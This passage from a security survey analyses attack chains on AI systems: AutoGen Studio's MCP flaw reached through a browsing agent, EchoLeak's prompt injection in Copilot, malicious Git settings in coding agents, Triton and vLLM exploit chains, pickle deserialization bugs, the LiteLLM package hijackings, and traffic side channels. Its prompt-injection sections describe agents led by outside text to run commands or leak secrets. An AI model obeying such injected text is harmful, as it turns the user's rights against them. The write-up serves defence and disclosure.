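Each of these flaws looks minor without the others. The developer can already run any program on the computer, so the unchecked command gives them nothing new. The missing login matters little if no outsider can connect, as does the weak origin check if connections still require a login. This reasoning holds only if the service is private to one machine. If a developer opened it to a network, the missing login and the unchecked command would be enough for an attacker to run code, because the attacker's own program can send any origin value.

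To demonstrate the chain, the researchers built a small agent that summarises web pages and gave it the address of a hostile page. Within seconds, the Windows calculator opened on the developer's desktop. Security researchers often use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for malware. AutoGen Studio had started the calculator with the developer's rights, so a real attacker could have read or deleted the developer's files.

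The page's script carried out the attack once the model opened the page, so the model did not have to follow any hidden instruction. An attacker could use prompt injection to send the agent there, but a user could also unknowingly trigger the script by asking for a summary of the page. Microsoft acknowledges that its prompt injection filter might catch text that steers an agent to the page but would not stop the script.

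Microsoft's account of the origin check is not entirely convincing. Microsoft says that anything the agent loads takes on the machine's local identity. But a browser normally takes the origin from the page's address, wherever the browser is running, so a page from the attacker's site should fail the check in the agent's browser too. The demonstration ran on a single workstation. If the researchers also served the hostile page from that workstation, the page would have passed for that reason, and the same page on the open internet might not. An attacker would not have this problem with an agent that can run its own code, because the code could set any origin.

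### Who had the flawed version

Microsoft's post says the flawed MCP code was never released on PyPI, the public site from which most people install Python software. If so, only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its source code during a certain period were at risk.

The Hacker News (2026) found the code in two pre-release versions on PyPI. A normal installation would not have included it, because the installer skips pre-releases unless the user asks for one. At the time of the report, both versions were still available, and PyPI had no repaired version for people who had installed them. Few people were probably affected, but Microsoft's statement was too broad. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

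The fix changed two of the three links. AutoGen Studio now stores the command on the server under a one-time identifier and refuses connections whose identifier it doesn't recognize, so a page can no longer put a command in the connection request. MCP connections also go through the normal login check, but this adds no protection if the developer has turned logins off.

These changes protect only AutoGen Studio. Microsoft expects similar flaws elsewhere, since many developer tools trust any connection from the same computer. It recommends giving the browsing agent its own user account, container or virtual machine to separate it from the developer's private services. This is closer to a general solution than repairing each service, but it makes the agent less convenient to use.

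### The model as a carrier between trust zones

In both chains, an assistant connects a source that outsiders can write to, such as an inbox or the web, to an interface that trusts the assistant or its user. The designers had meant to keep the two apart. As an attack gadget, the assistant requires attacker-supplied content in a place where it will read it, and it gives the attacker a request that carries someone else's rights. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, in which the deputy takes instructions from almost any text.

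An attacker can use an assistant to send commands into a system or to extract secrets from it. In AutoJack, the assistant passed the attacker's command to a service that the attacker could not reach directly. EchoLeak used Copilot to send secrets out through a Teams function. That function would have been nearly useless to the attacker without Copilot, because the attacker had no secret to put in the address.

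This changes how developers should judge ordinary bugs. An unchecked command in a service that only its owner can use may deserve low priority. But the bug becomes serious if somebody installs a browsing agent on the same machine, even though the service hasn't changed. That person may not know the service is running.

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple test for leaks. A system is in danger if it has access to private data, reads text from outsiders and can send data out. EchoLeak relied on all three, and removing any one would have prevented the leak. The test is less useful for AutoJack, which needed only outside content and an interface that could start programs.

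The two chains also differ in reliability. A model may ignore an injected instruction or follow it badly, and Ravia doesn't report how often Copilot followed the instructions. An attacker could send more emails, but each one gives somebody another chance to notice. In AutoJack, the uncertain step is getting the agent to open the page, since the later steps are conventional software that should behave the same way every time.

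Filters on emails, links and commands only make particular attack routes harder to use. Developers could address the underlying mechanism with information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of text came from and limits what it may influence.

### When the carrier is not a model

Some recent attacks on AI agents follow the same pattern without involving the model. Git, the program most developers use to track code changes, keeps each project in a folder called a repository, along with a settings file. One setting, meant to make Git faster, names a program that Git runs to find out which files have changed.

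Coding agents often run Git in the background when they start, to check the project's state. If an attacker has prepared the project's Git settings file, Git then runs the attacker's program. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that Manifold Security found eight such flaws in seven coding agents. The attacker's program runs with the user's rights, outside the agent's sandbox and without asking for approval.

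In goose, one of the affected agents, this happens before the software contacts a model. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it happens before the user has said whether they trust the folder. Manifold says the weakness lies in the "ordinary plumbing" around the model. Training a model to resist prompt injection would not help, because the attack doesn't use a prompt.

The attack works only if the victim receives the repository as a folder with its settings intact, for example in an archive or on a shared drive. Git's "clone" command, the usual way to download a project, does not copy the sender's settings.

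When Manifold retested the agents on 1 September 2026, four of the eight flaws still worked, in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build and a second part of Claude Code. These were shipped products, unlike the AutoGen Studio code. OpenAI published its own entries for Codex that day. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026) shows that the flaw was not on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which is mild evidence that no attacks had taken place.

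A different Codex flaw does work through the model. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591*, if Codex follows instructions in a malicious repository, it can run a Git command that writes a file without asking the user. The command may change Codex's settings so that Codex later starts an MCP server chosen by the attacker, which can run code with the user's rights. On macOS and Linux, the default sandbox can stop the attack by blocking the write. It doesn't protect against the background Git flaws, because they start the attacker's program outside the sandbox.

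Fixes for the background flaws have not always lasted. In November 2025, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running one Git command before the user agreed to trust the folder. Manifold found the same startup behaviour in a version from June 2026, and Anthropic fixed it again soon after.

Turning off the one dangerous setting is not enough either, because other Git settings can also start an attacker's program. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the Codex desktop application that involves different settings. An agent that blocks dangerous settings by name can miss one, just as Copilot's filter missed a second way of writing a link. A safer design would ignore all settings that can start a program when they come from an untrusted repository, or run Git inside the sandbox too.

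## An inference server taken over through a chain of small bugs

The Git flaws let an attacker run a program through the software around a coding agent. Attackers can also get in through the inference server, the software that runs the model itself. In August 2025, the security company Wiz reported that an outsider could combine three flaws to take over NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server. SecurityWeek lists two of the flaws as high severity and one as medium, so none was critical.

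### What the server does and why attackers want it

An inference server loads a model's weights, usually into GPU memory, and keeps them there so the model is always ready. It groups requests from different users into batches, because a GPU can often process several requests in little more time than one. The server also moves a lot of data between programs. Copying it is slow, so the programs often use shared memory, a region that more than one of them can read and write.

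Anyone who controls the server can copy the weights, read every request and change any answer. An attacker who took over a guardrail's server would therefore not need the bit flip in *Cascade*.

Triton can run models from many frameworks, including PyTorch and TensorFlow, using a separate module, or backend, for each. Dataconomy's *Wiz finds exploit chain in Nvidia AI inference software* (2025) lists Microsoft, Amazon and American Express among Triton's users. The three flaws were in the Python backend. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that several other backends use it internally, so a company may depend on it without running any Python models.

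### From an error message to the server's memory

The Python backend has two processes, one that handles requests and one that loads and runs the model. They exchange messages through a shared memory region with a long random name, and the design relied on outsiders not knowing that name.

An attacker could learn the region's full name by sending a very large request. The backend failed to make enough room in the region and returned an error message that included the name.

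The name was useful because of a documented Triton feature. To avoid sending large inputs over the network, a client can put them in a shared memory region and tell Triton the region's name. Triton then reads the input from that region, and it can also write output to a shared region. But Triton didn't check whether the region belonged to the client. An attacker could register the backend's private region and then send ordinary-looking requests that made Triton read from it or write to it. This is another confused deputy, because Triton used its own rights to the memory on behalf of an attacker who had none.

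The private region also held pointers, which are memory addresses that the backend follows. By changing one, an attacker could make the backend read or write outside the region. They could also forge messages between the two processes. As with the NVIDIA driver that GPUBreach exploited, the receiving program trusted the shared memory because only its partner was supposed to write there.

Wiz names these as routes to running code on the server but withholds the details, so its public evidence is much more complete for the first two steps than for the last. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) for August confirms that an out-of-bounds write in the Python backend might let a remote attacker run code. Red Hot Cyber gives the scores of all three flaws:

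| Flaw | What it gives the attacker | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23320 | The private region's name | 7.5 |
| CVE-2025-23334 | A read outside the intended memory | 5.9 |
| CVE-2025-23319 | A write outside the intended memory, and possibly control of the server | 8.1 |

### A similar chain at a hacking contest

Pwn2Own, a contest in which teams attack current software live, provides better evidence that such flaws lead to a takeover. In May 2025, Ho Xuan Ninh and Tri Dang took over Triton with a chain of four bugs and won $30,000, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025 Day Two Results* (2025).

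Their chain probably resembled the one Wiz found. Zero Day Initiative's *SharedMemoryManager Error Message Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) credits the same two people with finding CVE-2025-23320, the leak in the error message. The Zero Day Initiative also credits them with finding an out-of-bounds write in the handling of internal messages and an out-of-bounds read from shared memory. These two flaws have different CVE numbers from the ones Wiz reported but the same scores, 8.1 and 5.9.

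*Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, 2025) reports that Wiz also attacked Triton at the contest and failed. It doesn't give a reason, and Wiz may have tried a different exploit. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz's team took over Triton with a single bug. Triton inserted a model's name into a system command without checking it, so an attacker could put their own command in the name. NVIDIA had already found this bug in an internal audit, where four engineers found more than 20 bugs in Triton and a related product.

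### Why three moderate scores can hide a critical chain

The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For flaws like these, a score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up to one decimal place. The number for damage is 5.87 if the attacker can read and change everything and stop the service, and 3.60 if the attacker can read everything but do nothing else. The number for ease of attack is 3.89 if anyone on the network can carry out the attack without special conditions, and 2.22 if it depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control.

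MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) shows that NVIDIA classed the out-of-bounds write as a difficult attack, which gives it a score of 5.87 + 2.22 = 8.09, or 8.1. This is probably because the attacker has to know something about the server's memory that outsiders normally can't find out. But the error message leaks this kind of information. If that makes the whole chain an easy attack, the chain's score should be 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, or 9.8.

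A flaw's score can also reflect worse harm than its finders have demonstrated. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two other Triton bugs that could crash the service. Each scored 9.8 because memory corruption of this kind might also let an attacker run code.

A company that hurried to fix only flaws scored 9 or higher would therefore have put off fixing all three bugs in the chain Wiz reported. In this case it would have been lucky, because the update it installed to fix the two bugs from Trail of Bits would have fixed those three as well.

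### The most serious flaw of 2026

Several inference-server flaws of 2026 have a severity score of 9.8. The most serious is probably CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM, a popular server for language models. An attacker could exploit it through the user-facing interface just by submitting a video link, whereas most of the others require access to an internal connection that outsiders should not be able to reach.

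The vLLM attack was also a chain. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, vLLM responded to an invalid image with an error message that contained a memory address. Operating systems normally randomise such addresses, but the leak cut the number of possibilities from 4 billion to about eight, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*. A wrong guess would probably crash the server, so an attacker could try eight addresses but not billions.

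The second flaw was in a video decoder inside OpenCV, a library that vLLM uses. The decoder set aside more memory for a frame's brightness than for its colour. A malicious file could swap the two, making the decoder write the brightness data into the smaller space and overwrite the memory after it. With the leaked address, an attacker could use this to run code.

The vLLM and Triton chains both start with an error message that reveals too much and end with memory corruption. The vLLM chain has one CVE, which Orca Security lists with a score of 9.8, while the Triton chain has three with lower scores. The scores differ at least partly because of how the flaws were filed.

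OX Security's figure of millions of servers is doubtful. Its post cites three million downloads of vLLM a month, but one server can account for many downloads, and only servers that offered a video model were at risk. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when it wrote about the flaw.

Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, had a single bug that may have exposed more machines. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) gives an estimate of over 300,000 servers and a severity score of 9.1. A malformed model file made Ollama read memory past the end of the file's data and save it in a new model. The attacker could then have Ollama upload that model to a server they chose. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that neither creating nor uploading the model required a login, and that the leaked memory could include users' conversations and passwords for other services.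 The bug does not give an attacker control of the server, but a stolen password could be the first step in a chain.

### The same mistake in many servers

Many of the other critical flaws involve unsafe deserialization. When one program sends an object to another, it converts the object into bytes, and the receiver deserializes them, or rebuilds the object. Python's pickle format contains instructions for rebuilding the object as well as data. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, explains that the receiver executes these instructions while loading the message. Anyone who can send a pickle to a server that loads it can therefore run code on that server.

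Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced this mistake through several projects. In 2024, the company found that Meta's Llama Stack loaded pickles from a ZeroMQ connection that required no login. ZeroMQ is a library for passing messages between programs. The company then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a comment that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed code from both.

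Oligo Security probably overstates the role of copying when it blames the whole series on it. It gives no comparable evidence that Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM shared code with the others. Their developers may have made the mistake independently, because ZeroMQ's Python library has a convenient function that receives a message and loads it as a pickle.

The mistake recurred in 2026. CERT/CC reported two such flaws in SGLang in March, and its *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) reported a third in another component in July. OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) list critical deserialization flaws in two more servers, KTransformers and LightLLM. LMDeploy checked that each message was of the right type only after loading it, according to VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe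 Pickle Deserialization*, so an attacker's code would run before the check.

Developers often don't require a login for these connections because they intend them only for their own machines. LMCache, which stores models' intermediate results so that servers can reuse them, accepts connections only from the same machine by default. But The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that LMCache's example Kubernetes setup opens the connection to the network. An administrator who follows that example can lose the protection of the default. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* reports the same problem in SGLang's official installation guide.

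Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, but only some clearly belonged to inference servers. Many other kinds of software also use ZeroMQ.

Inference servers also have flaws that don't involve pickle. In November 2026, VulnCheck disclosed a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 in the part of llama.cpp that spreads a model over several machines. Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, explains that the server skipped a safety check when a piece of data was empty, which allowed an out-of-bounds write.

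These are familiar programming mistakes. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 security advisories for software connected with language models. Code injection came up 24 times, and command injection and unsafe deserialization came up 22 times each. The study found no type of coding mistake specific to language models. The remedies are familiar too. One remedy for unsafe deserialization is to use a format such as JSON, which carries only data, so loading a message does not run the sender's code.

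### What patching, isolation and separate processes would have prevented

Nir Ohfeld of Wiz told reporters that Triton version 25.07 fixed the whole chain. Wiz had reported the chain to NVIDIA 81 days before the update came out, and owners had no fix to install in the meantime. NVIDIA did not fix the bug in the handling of model names until September. Its *Security Bulletin* (2025) for that month also describes another way an attacker could find and corrupt the Python backend's shared memory, though NVIDIA expected such an attack only to stop the service.

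Fixes can also be incomplete. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* describes how vLLM's developers repaired two earlier flaws but missed two files. As a result, vLLM could still run code that came with a downloaded model, even if the user had forbidden it. The July flaw in SGLang and the LMCache flaw had no patches when they were disclosed.

Fixing one bug may be enough to break a chain. If vLLM's developers had removed the address from the error message and fixed nothing else, most attempts to exploit the decoder would have ended in a crash. The protection would have lasted only until somebody found another leak. In Triton, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz did find a second way to get memory addresses, by loading a malicious model.

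Network isolation would have kept strangers from sending pickles to internal connections or attacking Triton directly. If the company's own application passed users' questions to Triton, the application would have had to block requests to register shared memory. Isolation would have done less for vLLM, because an application that accepts videos has to pass them on to the model. Isolation also fails if the attacker already controls another machine on the network. A firewall in front of LMCache lowers the risk, but any machine it lets through can still run code there.

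Triton already ran models in a separate process, but the chain went through the memory that process shared with the main server. Stricter file permissions would probably not have helped, because Triton needed access to that memory and used it on the attacker's behalf. Separation would have helped more in vLLM. If the video decoder had run in its own restricted process, without access to the weights or other users' requests, an attacker who took it over would have gained much less.

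A single attack can compromise several machines if they all load the same message. AMD's AITER, a library that speeds up AI models on the company's GPUs, sends pickles to its worker processes. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121*, one malicious pickle can run the attacker's code on every remote worker at once.

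## A poisoned package inside the AI software stack

An attacker who gets malicious code into a package that a company installs doesn't have to find a bug in a server like Triton or vLLM, or reach that server over the network. The company itself installs the code behind its firewall and runs it with whatever permissions the AI system has.

In a small example for *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues inserted a malicious Python package into a model of the kind anyone can publish on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The package sent the victim's queries to a server the attacker controlled. A user would probably not have noticed, since copying a query doesn't change the answer.

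The paper describes this in two sentences and gives no measurements. It doesn't name the model, explain how the package gets onto the victim's computer or report whether a malware scanner would catch it. Unsurprisingly, a program inside a pipeline can copy the data that passes through it. The hard part is getting the program there, and the best evidence on that comes from real attacks.

### How a download comes to run code

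A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, but loading one can run an attacker's code. PyTorch's traditional file format makes this possible because it uses pickle, as in the inference servers. Some models also come with their own Python code, because the standard libraries don't support their design, or with a list of extra packages to install.

A package can run code when a program imports it, and some packages run a build script during installation. A less familiar mechanism is Python's path configuration file, which is meant to tell Python where to look for code. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that such a file can run code whenever any Python program starts on the machine, even one that never uses the package.

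Almost every component of an AI pipeline needs packages, and each package brings in others that the developer never chose. Suppose a system depends on 300 packages, and attackers have a 0.1% chance of hijacking each one in a given year (both numbers are invented for illustration). If the hijackings are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. In the 2024 survey, Banerjee and colleagues argued that verifying all this code is infeasible because there is so much of it, the interactions between libraries are hard to model, and the code keeps changing.

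### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets an application call models from OpenAI, Anthropic and many other providers through one interface. Companies also run it as a gateway for all their requests to models, so it often holds their API keys for every provider they use. *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) points out that some developers have LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks such as DSPy and CrewAI can install it as a dependency.

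The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's developers used in the automated system that tests and builds the package. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, attackers rewrote Trivy's Git tags on 19 March. A Git tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to a particular state of the code, and anyone with enough rights to a project can point it elsewhere. Projects set up to download a familiar version of Trivy got the attackers' version instead, which collected passwords and keys.

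PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the LiteLLM attack to an API token exposed in this way. An API token is a password for programs, and this one let its holder publish new versions of LiteLLM. On 24 March the attackers used it to upload two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, so they didn't have to change LiteLLM's public source code or go through its normal release process.

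The malicious code searched for environment variables (settings that often include passwords), cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and the SSH keys that developers use to log in to other machines. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) adds that the code encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.7, the code ran only when a program imported LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also included a path configuration file that ran the code the next time Python started. PyPI slightly oversimplifies this by writing that the malware ran on installation.

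That file led to the attack's discovery. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again, and the cycle repeated until one user's computer ran out of memory. The user, McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the finding. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

LiteLLM's maintainers say the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's download count supports the longer figure. At the usual rate, which PyPI puts at about 1,700 installations a minute, there would be about 68,000 in 40 minutes, but people downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. That is 46% of the installations expected over 2 hours and 32 minutes, in line with PyPI's estimate that 40% to 50% of installations fetch the latest version.

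The number of victims is unknown and hard to infer from downloads, because one build server may download a package hundreds of times and one infected machine may hold the passwords to many others. Corgea (2026) cautions that the large counts of exposed organisations published in August were reconstructions, not confirmed thefts, and that many of those organisations may have lost their credentials earlier, through Trivy.

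LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made container for the gateway, was clean because its maintainers had specified exact versions of everything in it. The people at risk had installed LiteLLM without specifying a version, or used an agent framework or MCP server that installed it that way.

Three days later, malicious versions of telnyx, a package for telephone services, appeared on PyPI. Datadog Security Labs attributes the attacks on both packages to a single campaign that had already reached Trivy, the JavaScript package index npm and the security company Checkmarx. According to PyPI, such campaigns spread when malware on a developer's machine steals publishing tokens, which the attackers use to infect more packages and steal more tokens.

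### A malicious release from the official pipeline

LiteLLM's maintainers rebuilt their release system after March. They separated its parts, began signing their Docker images and adopted Trusted Publishers, a PyPI feature that replaces the long-lived token with one that expires soon after the build pipeline receives it. Attackers still published malware through the new system in October.

Wang (2026) reconstructs the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. On 27 May, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository, and the file contained the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. The team soon removed the file and noted that it had to cancel the key, but never did. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents had been using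 this token to propose code changes, which requires far fewer rights than an owner has.

The attacker then ran programs in LiteLLM's internal repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers. They tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a malicious repository but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction.

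A release normally also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang concedes that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule.

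LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The download count for October in this comparison comes from Wiz, as reported by Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| First access | Compromised Trivy scanner | Master key in a public repository |
| Route to PyPI | Direct upload with a stolen token | Official release pipeline |
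| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official Docker image | Clean | Infected |

The October malware also ran every time Python started, and it stole the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports a second part that contacted the attacker every hour and could download and run new code. Removing the package from PyPI did not remove the malware from machines that had already installed it.

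### What the next gadget gets

An attacker who uses a poisoned package as a gadget needs publishing rights to the package and a victim who installs the new version. The attacker can then run code inside the victim's system, and usually also gets passwords for other systems.

Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the October upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach from this release.

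Stolen credentials could also give attackers the access that other attack chains require. A database password might let an attacker plant texts for retrieval without the LangChain flaw. A Kubernetes token with enough rights would let them start a program in the victim's cluster and choose the machine it runs on, which would provide the co-location that the Rowhammer attack on the guardrail requires. Nobody has reported either use of the LiteLLM credentials.

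The idea of using software access to prepare a hardware attack comes from the 2024 survey, where it is only a proposal. Banerjee and colleagues list malicious packages among the causes of data leaks. They also describe attackers who run programs beside an AI pipeline in a public cloud, and others who gain access to system logs and process scheduling. A poisoned package could connect these threats by placing the victim's job next to the attacker's, or by signalling when a computation starts and stops so an observer knows which part of a noisy timing measurement matters.

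The second use makes sense only in special cases. A package in the same process as the model can usually read the queries and weights directly, as the one in the *Cascade* example did with queries, so it doesn't need to infer them from timing. A side channel is useful if the secret is in another process or if the package can't send anything out.

### Fixed versions and waiting periods

A lock file lists the exact version of every package along with a hash, a short string calculated from the package file's contents. The installer rejects any file whose hash doesn't match. A developer with a lock file from before the LiteLLM attacks would have avoided both, unless they updated it while a malicious version was on PyPI. The lock file would then have recorded the malware's hash as the correct one.

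Developers also have to pin the versions of their build tools, and a version label may not be enough. The attack on Trivy worked because Git tags can be moved to a different commit, so PyPI advises maintainers to name the exact commit, whose identifier is itself a hash. Docker tags can also be moved. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to infected images in October. A company that downloaded its usual image again that day could have received the malware without changing any settings.

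A waiting period is simpler. Developers can tell the installer to ignore anything published in the last three days, for example, which would have kept out both LiteLLM attacks by a wide margin. If everyone waited, some malware could go undiscovered for longer. Security companies would still catch some of it because they examine new packages without waiting, and Singh published an analysis on the day of the October attack. But an ordinary user's crash exposed the March malware.

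The more serious drawback is that waiting also delays security fixes, and a published fix shows attackers where the bug was. LiteLLM's maintainers worry that AI agents can now study these fixes, so they give some customers the most important ones privately before publishing them. PyPI recommends combining the waiting period with a scanner that lets known security updates through.

### What a valid signature proves

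A signature shows that a file came from whoever controls a certain key or pipeline. Provenance is a signed record of how a file was built and from what source. Checking signatures and provenance would have helped against an attack like the one in March, where the attackers uploaded files without using the official pipeline. Trusted Publishers would have helped too, because it uses short-lived publishing tokens, so there would have been no long-lived token for Trivy to leak. A malicious tool running in the publishing step itself might still use the short-lived token before it expired.

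*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post by the LiteLLM competitor Mozilla.ai, overstates the protection this setup provides when it says a compromised developer account "cannot be used to publish a malicious package". The October attacker published one by using stolen accounts to run the official pipeline, and a user who checked its signature would have found it valid. In November, LiteLLM stopped signing with a stored key, so there is no longer a key to steal, but a hijacked pipeline could still sign malware.

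Comparing the package with the public source code would have been more effective. Singh did this and found an extra line in a build file that copied a hidden folder into the finished package. The folder was missing from both the public repository and the source archive on PyPI. The release label also pointed to code marked as version 1.108.0 instead of 1.107.0.

However, an automatic comparison would have to tolerate some differences, because four other files in the malicious release also differed from the public code, as they did in LiteLLM's legitimate releases. An attacker with the owner's rights could also have put the malware in the public repository. It would then have passed the comparison, though somebody reading the changes might have noticed it.

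### Outgoing traffic and model files

Both LiteLLM attacks sent stolen data to unfamiliar domains, as did the package in *Cascade*. A firewall that allowed connections only to approved services would have stopped these transfers. It might not have stopped the October backdoor from getting its instructions, because the backdoor read its server's address from a file on GitHub, which many development machines need to reach. Blocking that server would have been the next defence. Attackers can also send data out through an approved service, as EchoLeak showed with Microsoft Teams.

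Installing fewer packages avoids some attacks. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, the package for using Mistral's models. LiteLLM was unaffected because it sends requests to Mistral without that package.

The usual advice for model files is to use a data-only format such as safetensors, which stores the weights and their names and cannot include instructions. This removes the danger of loading a pickle, but it may not have stopped the attack in *Cascade*, where the malicious code was in a Python package that could accompany weights in any format. The program that reads a data-only file can also have bugs, and in Ollama a malformed model file was enough to leak the server's memory. A safe format also doesn't protect against bad weights. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in image classifiers by changing a single weight, which safetensors would store like any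 other number.

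## Hardware leaks that supply what an attack on a model lacks

A poisoned package can read users' queries because it runs inside the AI system. An outside attacker may still be able to see how long the system takes, how much data it sends, or what passes along the wires between its chips. These leaks could supply information that an attack on a model needs but the service doesn't disclose. Two proposed chains would use them, one to find out what was in a model's training data and one to copy the model, but neither proposal includes measurements. Most leaks that researchers have measured reveal what users are asking.

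### Reading a model's confidence from a wire

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record, such as one patient's file, was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so an attacker needs the model's confidence scores. The attacker also needs to know how high a record's score must be to suggest that it was in the training data, because an easy record gets a high score whether or not the model was trained on it.

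The attacker usually trains shadow models, which imitate the target, to learn how its scores differ between records that were in its training data and records that weren't. This comparison is possible on the shadow models because the attacker picks their training data. Training them takes a lot of computing, and the imitation works best if the attacker knows the target's design.

In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues propose that a hardware attacker could skip the shadow models by attaching a device to the links between components and reading the confidence scores as they pass. They describe this in one paragraph and give no experiment, target system or success rate.

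The tapped link would give the attacker the target's real scores, but not the scores that unseen records would get. The attacker could use a fixed cut-off instead of the shadow models, but it would wrongly flag many easy records.

The scores may also never cross the link, because a server that picks each word on the GPU needs to send out only that word's number. In a compound system, the query enhancer may reword the record before the model sees it, so the attacker would get the score of a different text.

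### Copying a model in two steps

The 2024 survey by Banerjee and colleagues describes a similar combination for stealing a model, starting with a side channel that reveals the model's architecture (the types and sizes of its layers). A larger layer moves more data and takes longer to compute, so measuring how busy the hardware is can reveal the layer's size. An attack called DeepSniffer works roughly this way, while DeepEM measures the chip's electromagnetic emissions, so the attacker must be close to it.

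In the second step, the attacker sends the target model many queries and trains several copies on its answers until one is as accurate as the original. This step needs only ordinary access to the service, but many such attacks assume the attacker already knows the model's architecture. The side channel is supposed to make that assumption realistic.

The survey cites earlier work for each step but reports no test of the whole chain. The first step probably still requires co-location, since the survey describes physical access to a cloud service's machines as infeasible. It also notes that cloud systems mostly turn off performance counters, one of the better sources of such measurements.

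A large language model's architecture may be less valuable to an attacker than its weights. Many models have similar designs, while training a good copy takes an enormous number of answers from the original and a lot of computing. Even an equally accurate copy would have different weights, though it might still help find jailbreak suffixes if they transferred to the original. The GPU attackers who read another program's memory had a more direct route, because that memory contained the weights.

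### Topics in encrypted traffic

The evidence is much better for *Whisper Leak*, the attack that guesses a conversation's topic from packet sizes and delays. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time. Encryption hides the contents of each packet but adds a nearly constant amount to its length, so longer text makes a longer packet. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network can record these lengths.

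Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested their attack on one topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent each of 28 models 100 versions of a question about it, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the traffic and tested them on versions of the question left out of training.

They scored each classifier on how well it caught the target conversations without false alarms. Guessing would score about 50%. The paper's text puts 17 of the 28 models above 98%, but its table has only 12 above 98% and 17 above 97%. The classifier for the least exposed model, one of Amazon's, scored 71%.

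The researchers also project that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could catch at least 5% to 20% of those conversations on 17 models with no false alarms (100% precision). On eight of these models, the eavesdropper could catch half.

This projection is fragile. If the eavesdropper catches a share r of the target conversations and wrongly flags a share f of the others, precision is

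r / (r + 10,000f).

Several models have a precision of 10.5% at r = 0.5, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations. The test set probably contained that many, a fifth of the 11,716. The perfect scores therefore seem to mean zero false alarms in about 2,340 tries. A true false-alarm rate of one in 800 would still be consistent with that result and would produce about 13 false alarms per 10,000 conversations. Microsoft acknowledges in its announcement of *Whisper Leak* that the amount and variety of data limit these projections.

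A patient eavesdropper could do better by watching the same person over many conversations. The classifiers also improved with more training data.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect:

| Fix | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Random text added to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens sent at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
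| Fake packets mixed in | 98.1% | 93.3% |

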